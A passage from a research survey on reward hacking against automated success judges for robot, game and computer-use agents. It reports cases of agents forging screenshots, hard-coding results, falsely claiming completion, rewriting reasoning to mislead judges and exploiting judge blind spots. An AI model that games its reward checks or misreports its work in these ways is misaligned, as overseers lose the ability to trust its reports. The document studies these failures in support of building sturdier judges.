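where 1[s ≥ q] is 1 if the threshold is reached and 0 otherwise. For the reward that uses the latest frame, this raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the Montezuma score from 0.142 to 0.162. In Crafter it lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0, probably because an agent there has to drink and eat again and again, and the subtraction penalises repetition.

### Generous labels

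A describer can also make errors of its own by crediting the agent with more than the recording shows. Its training captions are one likely cause. People seldom write captions for movements that led nowhere, and everyday verbs such as "opened" or "put away" imply both a purpose and a result. Captions can make even an idle moment sound purposeful, as in one human caption for Crafter, "You just stared at the sea".

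Some systems add the purpose by hand. Sumers and colleagues asked their describer only "What is this object?" and put "Lift a" in front of the answer, which labeled every recording as a deliberate lift. They had already discarded the attempts in which the agent lifted nothing, about 3% of the total, which would otherwise have entered the training data as lifts. None of these studies counted how often a describer that can choose its own words presents accidental motion as deliberate.

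When a recording is ambiguous, a describer tends to guess a likely answer. Sumers and colleagues saw this when they gave their describer 32 worked examples that named the ten objects in the task. The share of labels with the right name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the success rate of the agent trained on the labels fell from 64.4% to 52.9%. Wrong labels had often been harmless nonsense, such as "raycasting object", but with the examples they nearly always named another of the ten objects, sometimes one in the background. The describer's confidence scores helped identify these guesses, and success rose to 78.6% after the researchers dropped the less confident half of the labels.

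*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models as direct judges of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.77. The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole. In such ambiguous cases the models leaned towards "success", and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. This explanation of the errors is based on the reasoning of a single model, so it may not hold for all 13. Two of the models trained specially to detect robot failures had the opposite fault and called nearly everything a failure.

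An automatic judge's verdict may depend little on the outcome of a run. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 automatic judges with expert verdicts on 1,302 runs by web agents. One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, recognised 78.3% of the successes when given a screenshot of the final page, and 64.5% of the runs it passed were real successes. With neither the screenshot nor the text of the final page, these figures fell only to 73.9% and 60.7%. The rest of the record, which can include the agent's own account of its progress, was enough for most of the judge's verdicts.

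Unfinished work can also count as finished because of the wording or the scale. The program that wrote exact captions in Crafter produced "mine stone" whenever the agent swung at a stone, even without the pickaxe that mining requires. Goals that made no sense in the agent's situation, such as mining stone without a pickaxe, made up 1.1% of all rewarded goals.

Lù and colleagues tested a design much closer to a describer and matcher. One model describes what changed from page to page, and a second reads these summaries and rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or higher counting as success. Only 52.5% of the runs it passed were real successes, the lowest figure of all the judges. The same language model reached 67.7% when it judged runs directly, and recognised nearly as many of the successes. The summaries may not be the only cause of the gap, because the direct judge gave a yes-or-no verdict,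 while the other could pass a run with a 4 out of 5. In another comparison, describing the final page did not lower the figure, which was 67.6% when GPT-4o saw a screenshot of the page and 67.7% when it read a caption.

The share of failures that a judge passes matters more for training than its overall accuracy, but many papers leave it out. It follows from two figures they do report: precision, which is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, and recall, which is the share of successes that the judge recognises. With equal numbers of successes and failures,

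share of failures passed = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, tested judges that receive only the instruction and a video of the screen. On real agents' runs, Gemini 3 Pro had a recall of 90% and a precision of 75%, so it passed about 30% of the failures. The table adds other direct judges:

| Judge | Recordings | Failures passed |
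|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, in Song and colleagues | Agents on Ubuntu, ten tasks | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2, in the same study | Agents on Ubuntu, ten tasks | about 14% |
| Specially trained 8B model, in the same study | Agents on Ubuntu, ten tasks | about 13% |
| The same 8B model | Android | about 28% |
| Specially trained model in *Guardian* (2025) | Robot manipulation | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, in Navasardyan and colleagues | 30 scripted robot failures | 43% and 60% in two runs |

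These judges were given the goal, so the rates apply only partly to describers. The kinds of failure also differ. Song and colleagues created the Android failures by pairing recordings of successful work with instructions that don't fit, which is a different problem from work that stops just short of the goal. The robot judge caught 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress and at least 85% of those with a wrong object, a clumsy grasp or an open gripper. It caught only 76% overall, so it must have done considerably worse on the remaining kinds.

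If a policy succeeds in 2% of its attempts, as in the earlier calculation, and the judge performs like Gemini 3 Pro in the table, 94% of the rewarded attempts are failures.

### From recorded attempts to trained policies

An error rate measured on one set of recordings may not hold on another. The robot judge from *Guardian* has a balanced accuracy of about 0.84 on its own test sets. Navasardyan and colleagues ran it on 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. It scored 0.85 and 0.74 on the two sources its developers had created, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on the other eleven.

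*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) found a similar drop after training a direct judge on 52,598 robot recordings. The judge's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success higher than a random failure, was 0.993 on new attempts with the familiar robot and 0.890 on attempts from unfamiliar labs and robots. The original model had reached 0.900 on the unfamiliar attempts, so the training did not help there.

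Nobody chose those unfamiliar recordings to fool the judge, whereas training favours attempts that do. Let w be the share of failures that are of a certain kind and e the share of that kind that the describer and matcher reward. The overall false-positive rate is

Σ w · e

summed over all kinds of failure. A frozen describer and matcher keep every e fixed, but the policy changes every w. Suppose that the habit of holding the cup above the sink, which always earns the reward, makes up 2% of failures, and that 3% of all other failures earn it too. An audit would report a false-positive rate of about 5%. If training raises the share of the habit to 60%, the rate becomes 61%.

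Huang and colleagues report a case that seems to fit. One of their Crafter rewards had a reported precision of 98% on recorded pairs, yet agents trained with it scored 10.8, against 16.8 for agents trained without it. They attribute the gap to false rewards on trajectories unlike the recorded ones. The 98% is questionable because the same table gives a recall of 97% and an F1 score of 0.85, which together imply a precision of about 76%.

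A larger sample of the same recordings helps only up to a point. If a habit that fools the describer accounts for one failure in 500, an audit of 200 failures has a 67% chance of containing no example of it. A policy that fails 100,000 times during training would show the habit about 200 times, even if the habit never became more common, and earn the reward each time.

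## Written claims and fabricated evidence of success

An agent that can write can change its description more easily with text than with any gesture or camera angle. If it writes "the cup is now in the sink", the describer can repeat this even if the cup never appeared in its input. Writing the sentence takes the same effort whether the task is easy or impossible.

A written claim does carry some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

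P(success | claim) / P(failure | claim) = [p(claim | success) / p(claim | failure)] × P(success) / P(failure)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, always says so when it does, and falsely claims success in 5% of its failures. Its claims of success are then true 83% of the time. If training teaches the policy to claim success every time, that figure falls to 20%, and the claim carries no information. A frozen describer still gives the claim the same weight as before. It probably learned to rely on such statements from ordinary writing, where people who say they have booked a hotel usually have.

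How easily a policy can exploit the goal describer with false text depends on where the text appears. The policy writes its own reasoning and closing message, and nothing in the environment prevents it from writing something false there. It also chooses the contents of the files it creates, but creating a file takes actions, and a complete log of them can show that the policy never measured a number it reported. Words on objects in view were usually written by someone else, so the policy can only influence which of them appear on camera. These distinctions are less clear on a computer, where a screenshot of a document the policy typed shows its own words as part of the environment.

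### Rewriting only the reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of an agent's reasoning. The experiment used direct judges, which received the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and the reasoning and answered "success" or "failure". It involved no training. Each step of a trajectory consists of an observation o, a piece of reasoning c and an action a. A language model rewrote every c and left every o and a unchanged:

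(o₁, c₁, a₁), (o₂, c₂, a₂), … → (o₁, c̃₁, a₁), (o₂, c̃₂, a₂), …

The true outcome is the same before and after, so a judge that relied on the actions and screenshots would give the same verdict.

The experiment used nine judges and 800 trajectories from 659 web tasks. The published error rates imply that 440 of the trajectories were successes and 360 were failures. Two of the five kinds of rewriting changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more deliberate. The other three invented progress, blamed the website for problems it didn't have, or reinterpreted the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it.

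Invented progress raised the false-positive rate the most, by 20 to 30 points for two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. GPT-4o passed about 105 of the 360 failures with their original reasoning and about 203 with the rewritten reasoning. A confident style alone added 5 to 10 points, and a deliberate style had less effect. The abstract's "up to 90%" is a relative increase.

In one trajectory, the agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The rewritten reasoning contained the false claim that the agent had selected the right date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict to success, although the wrong click was still in the record. Other judges accepted a thorough search in place of an answer. One passed an agent that had submitted a contact form instead of finding a hotel.

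The next table shows four of the judges. F1 combines precision and recall, and the last two columns give the rise in the false-positive rate in percentage points.

| Judge | F1, original reasoning | Failures passed, original reasoning | Rise with invented progress | Rise when the judge has a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 16% | 7.5 | 3 |
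| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.81 | 42% | 36 | 32 |

A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict its robustness. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have nearly the same F1 score, but invented progress affected GPT-4o more than three times as much. The false-positive rate on the original trajectories looks like a better predictor, at least for these four judges.

GPT-5 supplied 500 of the 800 labels and was checked against a human annotator on only 50 tasks. It agreed with the annotator on all 50, but the scores of two other models on the same tasks imply that at most four were successes. That is too few to show much about how often GPT-5 mistakes a success for a failure. Any such mistakes would mean that some of the "false positives" were correct, but they wouldn't affect the main finding that judges changed their verdicts when only the words had changed.

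The warning in the table told judges to base their decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. It helped every judge shown, but didn't fully solve the problem for any of them. Giving the judge a list of key requirements to check also helped, though less consistently. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments did little against invented progress. GPT-4o's false-positive rate rose by about 93% of its starting value with four votes and by 84% with 32.

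The more effective defences cut the share of changed verdicts by up to 30 to 40% in relative terms, but they also made judges reject more real successes, lowering recall by 10 to 20 points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these defences mainly make judges stricter, without improving their ability to tell real progress from invented progress. Even removing the agent's reasoning lowered o4-mini's recall by about 13 points, because the reasoning also helps a judge understand what the actions were for.

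In one variant, which is closer to a describer, a separate model wrote a caption for each screenshot, and GPT-4o read the captions instead of the images. Invented progress in the reasoning still raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. The captions were based on the images alone, so the false claims reached GPT-4o only through the reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether a describer that reads both the reasoning and the images would copy an invented step into its description.

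In a case study in the same paper, agents wrote the misleading text themselves. Two agents built on the same model attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, the other to sound competent and play problems down. Their true success rates were similar, but the judges overstated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 points (GLM-4.1V) and 22.9 points (GPT-4o). Tone doesn't account for the whole overstatement, since GPT-4o passes many failed attempts regardless of tone. The instructions may also have changed what the agents did, so the rewriting experiment is stronger evidence.

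### Text in the scene

Vision-language models can also mistake words on an object for facts about it. The SCAM benchmark tested 99 of these models on photographs with misleading handwritten labels, and their accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. The drop for individual models ranged from about 3 points to 66.

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested the effect on a simulated household robot that has to find an object and carry it somewhere. The robot's original detector doesn't respond to written words, so they added CLIP to decide which object matched the instruction. Without any text present, the robot could bring the right object to its destination in only 59 of 1,199 episodes. When they placed misleading text along its route, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of those 59.

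A higher similarity threshold would not have solved the problem, because a threshold strict enough to exclude the planted text would also exclude the correct objects. The correct objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and Iranmanesh and Liu argue that the planted text scores about the same.

CLIP selected a target in this experiment rather than providing a reward, but some of the rewards described earlier use CLIP similarity, and visible text could plausibly raise them in the same way. Researchers planted the text, so the experiment does not test whether a policy would learn to write text or bring it into view. Training can reinforce that behaviour only if the policy happens to try it, which seems unlikely in a kitchen with few labels and much more likely on a computer, where the agent can type text onto the screen.

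### False claims in ordinary runs

Agents also make false claims without being asked to. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight models, using the final state of the database to determine whether each task had succeeded. In 616 of the 1,730 failures (36%), the agent said in its closing message that the work was done. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

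The rate also varied with the setting, from nearly half of all failures in airline and retail tasks to only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Because p(claim | success) in the formula above can't exceed 1, a claim of success multiplies the odds of success by at most about 2 in the airline and retail tasks and about 30 in the telecom tasks. Independent checking may explain the lower telecom rate, but telecom was the only setting that had it, and its tasks differed in other ways too.

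Advani found the same problem in a second benchmark, where agents report by setting a status field in a database. Two of the four agent designs always entered "success" when they finished, so the field carried no information about the outcome. The other two reported a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those the status was "success". A describer could easily mistake such a field for a reading from the environment, although the agent filled it in.

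Five direct judges were poor at telling false claims of success from real successes in a sample of 295 customer-service runs. The best combination of judge and instructions reached an AUROC of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges also rated a false claim of success as more complete than an honest admission of failure 70 to 82% of the time. A policy rewarded with these ratings would learn to stop admitting failure.

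Advani attributes this to the confident language of the closing messages, but that can't be the whole explanation. The judges' best result was still only 0.64 when they didn't see the closing message, and 0.61 when they saw none of the agent's words. They evidently also had trouble working out from the tool outputs whether the right changes had been made. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help either. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better on new tasks, at 0.83, so the record does contain usable clues. But when Advani rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style, about 20 to 25% of both the classifier's and the judges' verdicts changed.

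A judge that sees only the request and the final reply cannot detect some failures. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a scripted support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and reply flagged 34 to 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the correct runs equally often because its input was identical. When the same model had to check every step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Instructions to go step by step did not help Advani's judges, probably because a failure that arises naturally in a long conversation is much harder to find than one inserted fault in a scripted run.

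Two further audits suggest that the problem is widespread. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) counts a final response as overclaiming if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, and finds such responses across developers and levels of capability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) confirmed between 17 (Opus) and 55 (Sonnet) false claims of completion per model. Some occurred in runs that fully passed, so a false claim doesn't always mean that the task failed. Models that made more false claims also weren't more likely to game the test. The audit classed 14 of Sonnet's 97 assessed runs as gamed, compared with 49 of 97 for GPT-Sol.

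### Forged screenshots and hard-coded results

Checking a claim against a file or an image helps only if the agent didn't fabricate the file or image too. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 114 long tasks on a Linux desktop, such as repairing a program or building a dashboard. The agents had to combine the graphical interface with the command line and often had to deliver screenshots as evidence. The benchmark only evaluates finished models. It uses a direct judge, an agent running on GPT-5.5 that opens the delivered files and images and goes through the log of actions.

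The judge found several kinds of forgery. In one task, an astronomy program failed to start, so Claude Opus 4.7 plotted the data itself and delivered the plots under file names reserved for screenshots of the program. In another, the same model had to calculate a score from what was on the screen but chose a plausible number instead. GPT-5.5 cropped and relabelled a screenshot of one dashboard panel to stand in for two others. A forged image is harder for a describer to discount than a written claim because it looks like an observation.

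All agents had instructions not to fabricate evidence, including by the most tempting methods. An agent that couldn't take a screenshot could leave a note explaining why. Li and colleagues call this option cost-free, but it scored lower than a forgery the judge missed, because the agent lost the points for that screenshot.

A judge that saw only the final deliverables passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of the tasks (61), while the full audit passed it on 33.3% (38). A reward based on the first judge would have reinforced at least 23 runs that the audit rejected, more than a third of all the runs that judge passed. The drop was smaller for the other three GPT models in the comparison, and the smallest was 10.3 points.

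The published figures don't show how much of the drop is due to fabrication, because the audit adds both access to the log and a scan for nine patterns of cheating, which sets the score to zero if it finds one. Access to the log can lower a score even without cheating. The audit averages eight ratings, including efficiency and the correct use of tools, and a run needs at least 0.8 to pass. A run with acceptable results but a careless process can therefore pass the first judge and fail the audit.

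Li and colleagues classify 46% of GPT-5.5's failed runs as reward hacking, but this doesn't settle the question. The same share of the 76 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in the audit would be about 35, enough to account for all 23 tasks it lost in the audit. But up to 53 of the 76 had already failed with the first judge, and all 35 could be among those. The category also includes using the command line where the task required the graphical interface, which breaks a rule but need not involve forgery. Scoring the same runs with the log visible and the cheating scan switched off would separate the two effects.

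Fabrication was common. Across 1,735 failed runs by three leading models, forged images accounted for 17.6% of failures, almost as many as stopping too early, the most frequent kind. GPT-5.5 judged its own runs, but this is less of a concern because the judge had to quote evidence from the log before reporting cheating, and a co-author spot-checked the verdicts. Li and colleagues also say that the share of reward hacking rises steadily with a model's pass rate. This isn't strictly true in their own figures, since Opus 4.7 passed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.5 on the same software but had a much smaller share, about 30%. They suspect that training rewards plausible forgery more than honestly leaving a gap, but the benchmark can't test this because it has no data on how the models were trained.

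### Newer models

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe similar behaviour and some improvement. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that earlier models often invented tool calls and results as if a program had run, whereas Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool. Invented tool output is especially a problem when the describer receives the whole trajectory as text, unless the format clearly separates what the agent wrote from what the software returned.

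*Reward Hacking*, from the same notes, reports hacking rates on computer tasks that were impossible to complete. Mythos Preview used some form of hacking in 13.3% of cases, and in 3.8% when its instructions discouraged it. For the older Opus 4.6, the rate was higher with such instructions (31.6%) than without them (24.0%). These figures include other kinds of hacking besides forged evidence, but they fit the observation from WeaveBench that a prohibition alone may not be enough.

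The change in written reports may be larger. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. *Truthgate* (2026) also found little false reporting in a small study of coding agents. In five of 40 runs, a log that the agent could not edit showed that it had reported success too early, but the agent corrected itself each time before finishing. No run ended with a false claim, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

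A model's written reasoning isn't a safe source for a reward, even when average honesty improves. Anthropic says its later model Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

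## Training runs with robots and game agents

A judge's wrong verdict can change the policy during training, unlike in those audits, where the judges scored finished agents. Researchers can see the effect by plotting the reward and the true success rate over the same run.

### A judge that rewards unfinished work

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) plots judged reward and true success for a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from a direct judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. At every time step, the judge received the instruction and five frames of the attempt so far, and output 1 for "completed" or 0 for "not completed". Over five training runs, the judged reward rose, but true success, as measured by the simulator, stayed at zero. The judge often output 1 before the nut was on the peg, and the policy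 learned to trigger these false positives.

Querying the judge at every step makes the problem worse, because one misleading pose can earn reward repeatedly. Gumbsch and colleagues did this to make the effect easy to see. In their other experiments, the judge evaluates each attempt once, at the end.

The judge also missed nearly all real successes. On clips cut from three expert demonstrations, it output 1 for 0.6% of the finished clips and 5.3% of the unfinished ones. If those rates held for the policy's own attempts, putting the nut on the peg would have lowered its reward. The run is therefore a harsher test than one with a judge that is mostly right but sometimes marks failures as successes.

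Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training starts. Each demonstration of T steps yields T clips, each one step longer than the last, with a label for whether the task is complete yet. A second vision-language model sees the current instruction, its error rates and some clips that the judge got wrong, and proposes a new wording. The system keeps the new wording if it raises

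(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

This score puts almost all its weight on avoiding false positives. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00, while one that lets it recognise every success but pass 2% of the unfinished clips scores 0.99. The search rarely recovers once it finds an instruction that makes the judge reject everything, so the researchers run it ten times and keep the best result. The table shows how often the judge answered 1 before and after the rewriting.

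| Task | Unfinished clips | Finished clips |
|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Can into its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

When policies received one verdict per attempt, those trained on the rewritten instructions beat those trained on the original ones by up to 40% in one set of simulated tasks. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, success was about 20% higher after some 100 attempts, matching the result of training with a hand-written success check.

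The can and square nut tasks are the best evidence that false positives were what harmed training. In both tasks, the judge recognised fewer real successes with the new wording, yet the policies succeeded more often. The stick task can't support that explanation, because the original judge rejected all of these clips, and the new wording helped by providing some reward at all.

All the clips come from successful demonstrations, so none shows a robot doing something else entirely, and the 0% may not hold for a policy's own attempts. Some of the new wordings also have odd requirements: one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a green dot near the spout, and one for closing a box requires the box to be off the table. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that such an instruction may stop working if the scene looks different during training.

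### Depth and camera position

A student project for a 2025 reinforcement learning course at Stanford University examined the judge's poor depth perception. A simulated arm had to bring its gripper to a red target, and the vision-language model Gemma-3 scored a camera image to provide the reward. The students tested the trained policy on 100 random targets and measured the gripper's final positions. More than 80% of them lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's front axis, the line from the camera through the target. The gripper seemed to be at the target in the image, but it was often in front of or behind it. Only 7% of attempts ended close enough to count as successes.

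The students had seen the weakness before training. The reward had a correlation of 0.6 with closeness to the target when the gripper moved across the image, but −0.2 when it moved towards or away from the camera.

They then trained again with a front view in half of the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. An attempt succeeded if it ended within 0.05 units of the target. The success rate rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units. The students describe this as random camera angles, although they used only two views. Two views can be enough, because the lines of sight from two cameras cross only at the target.

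This is a student report on one robot task with few runs, and it gives the success rate before the fix as 7% in one place and 0% in another. The policy also need not have discovered a trick to produce the corridor, since a reward with no information about depth leaves the gripper free to stop anywhere along the line.

Human judges have the same problem. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. For the simulated robots, the instructions told people to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". In one task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's blog post on the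 project, which says the team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The quoted account gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Newer models trained for robotics still make related mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open.

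### More successes and more wrong drawers

In the nut and gripper runs, true success stayed near zero, which is easy to notice if someone measures it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, report runs in which success rose but the policy also learned an unwanted behavior. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a direct judge that receives the instruction and eight frames and returns a probability of success. Before training with this reward, the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed the task and pulled the upper drawer further open. Luo and colleagues measured both outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the judge does not receive.

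| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another video judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row is the control. The training runs used the same task, starting policy and training algorithm, so the extra wrong-drawer failures come from the judges. The failure also carried over to a real arm without further training. Over 120 trials per condition, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

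Robometer didn't prefer the wrong drawer. Its average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, but only 0.32 over all attempts, because most attempts achieved very little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises moving away from the starting policy:

d log p(c) / d(1/β) = E[r | c] − E[r]

Here p(c) is how often an outcome c occurs, r is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and both averages are over the starting policy's attempts. The formula holds when the penalty is strong. An outcome then becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, much as in the analysis by Shang and colleagues. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both have average rewards well above the overall average, and both replace attempts in which little happened. The formula predicts that they grow by nearly the same factor. In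 the runs, successes became 1.6 times as common and wrong-drawer failures 1.8 times.

An ordinary audit would probably have approved this judge. Its AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.85, but for successes against wrong-drawer failures it was 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The first figure is a weighted average, and wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of all failures:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

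When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It seems to detect that a robot is opening a drawer but not whether it is the one named in the instruction.

A second task produced a much larger effect. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the policy would exploit this only when a nearly identical red decoy was in the second position. In that arrangement, the share of attempts in which the policy stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, the policy stopped stacking the wrong cube, and success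 rose to 88% and 84%.

One of those two good results is less reassuring than it looks, because that arrangement only swapped the two cubes. The same preference for the second position now favored the correct cube, so the policy could succeed without the judge telling them apart.

In one variant, Luo and colleagues froze the drawer policy and trained only a small selector, which chose among 24 fixed noise inputs that make the policy move differently. Trained with group relative policy optimisation, the selector settled on the inputs with the highest Robometer scores. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and success fell in both runs.

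These results apply only partly to describers, because Robometer receives the instruction. The description "the robot opened the upper drawer" gives the matcher the information it needs to reject the attempt, while "the robot opened a drawer" would hide the mistake. With the more specific description, hindsight relabelling, as in the method of Xu and colleagues, could also use the attempt as a correct example of a different instruction. Luo and colleagues didn't test written descriptions.

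### The NetHack Oracle

Game agents can also change the input to a success check. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents in NetHack, a dungeon game that displays short text messages such as "The door opens." The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play, and a small network learned a reward from its choices. The reward depends on text about what happened, as it does with a describer, but the game generated the text and no matcher compared it with a commanded goal.

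In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. It received the learned reward plus a reward of 50 from the game environment for reaching the Oracle. It succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns before it met a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse. Eating the corpse causes hallucinations, which in NetHack make the player see monsters as other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If the game happened to display that monster as the Oracle, the environment's success check marked the task as complete.

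The agent fooled this coded check, which tested the displayed character without accounting for the hallucination. Llama 2 had not mistaken anything for the Oracle. Its preferences rewarded exploring, fighting and staying alive, which gave the agent the skills to reach the hallucination. An agent trained on the task reward alone found neither the trick nor the Oracle. When Llama 2 received a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. Agents also had some success, though less, on a modified task that doesn't count success during hallucination.

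The case is therefore not evidence that language models misdescribe behaviour, but it does show a risk for any describer that sees only what the agent sees. Such a describer would see the Oracle next to the player, and to avoid being fooled it would have to notice the abbreviation "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen and know what it means. The case also shows that a measure of true success can be wrong, since the 30% came from the same check that the agent had fooled. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story, give the figure as 40%. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) notes the problem but keeps the task as a benchmark, so an agent can succeed at it without finding the Oracle.

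A Minecraft agent, also in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, exploited a coded check in a similar way. By clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, it made the item appear without crafting it. The check triggered the reward, but the item was useless, which limited the exploit because the agent needed real tools to get the larger rewards later in the game. A version that started with better crafting habits didn't adopt the exploit.

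The case in that collection closest to a describer comes from a system that generated programming puzzles, not from a robot or a game. One language model wrote puzzles meant to require certain skills, and a second model read each puzzle and listed the skills it needed. The system kept puzzles that filled gaps in its existing set. When it started with only three examples, the first model began to add comments claiming skills that the code didn't use, and the second model copied those claims into its list. Showing the second model only the code solved this. The system selected puzzles and did not train the model that wrote them, but the false claims got into the second model's description, as a false claim of success would.

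Video generators have more direct control over what the judge sees than the hallucinating agent does, because they produce the video itself. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a generator to produce videos of an agent solving a maze, with a vision-language model as the judge. The generator learned to show the agent moving confidently along plausible but wrong paths. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) found that some generated robot videos scored highly without showing the task being done. These results probably overstate how easily a real robot could fool the same judges, because a real robot has to obey physics.

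### Runs without exploitation

Other runs on judged rewards worked. In the Stanford student project, Gemma-3 rewards led to success rates of 100% in a small grid world and 93% in a taxi game. The same model had failed badly on depth, but depth doesn't matter in either game because both are flat. On the mug task, training with Demo2Reward worked nearly as well as training on the true success signal.

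A low success rate doesn't prove exploitation. In the student project's grid world, an agent trained with a CLIP-based similarity reward never succeeded. Nearly all positions had such similar rewards that the agent moved at random. Gumbsch and colleagues also trained policies on RoboReward in two simulated tasks, with three ways of scaling its scores, and none succeeded consistently. They suspect that a judge trained on real robot videos doesn't transfer well to simulation. Calling such a failure reward hacking would require evidence that the judged reward went up.

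*SOLE-R1* (2026) trains robots using only rewards from a video-language model. It counts an attempt as successful if the goal condition holds at any moment, even if the robot then drops the object. This criterion is common in this kind of robot learning, but it can hide the fact that a policy never learned to finish the task.

*QT-Opt* (2018) used a crude visual reward, yet a real robot learned to grasp objects from a bin with 96% success. To check a grasp, the robot moved its arm out of the camera's view and took a picture, then tried to drop the object back into the bin and took another. The grasp counted as a success if the two pictures differed enough. Holding the hand in front of an object, as in the 2017 case, would earn no reward, because the arm is out of view and there is no object to drop. Of the 28 grasps that the check marked as failures, three were actually successes. The researchers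 did not report a similar review of the grasps marked as successes, where any exploitation would have appeared.

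## Which error a policy exploits first

A describer makes many kinds of error, but a policy trained against it usually settles on one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which error comes first. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = N × p × FPR

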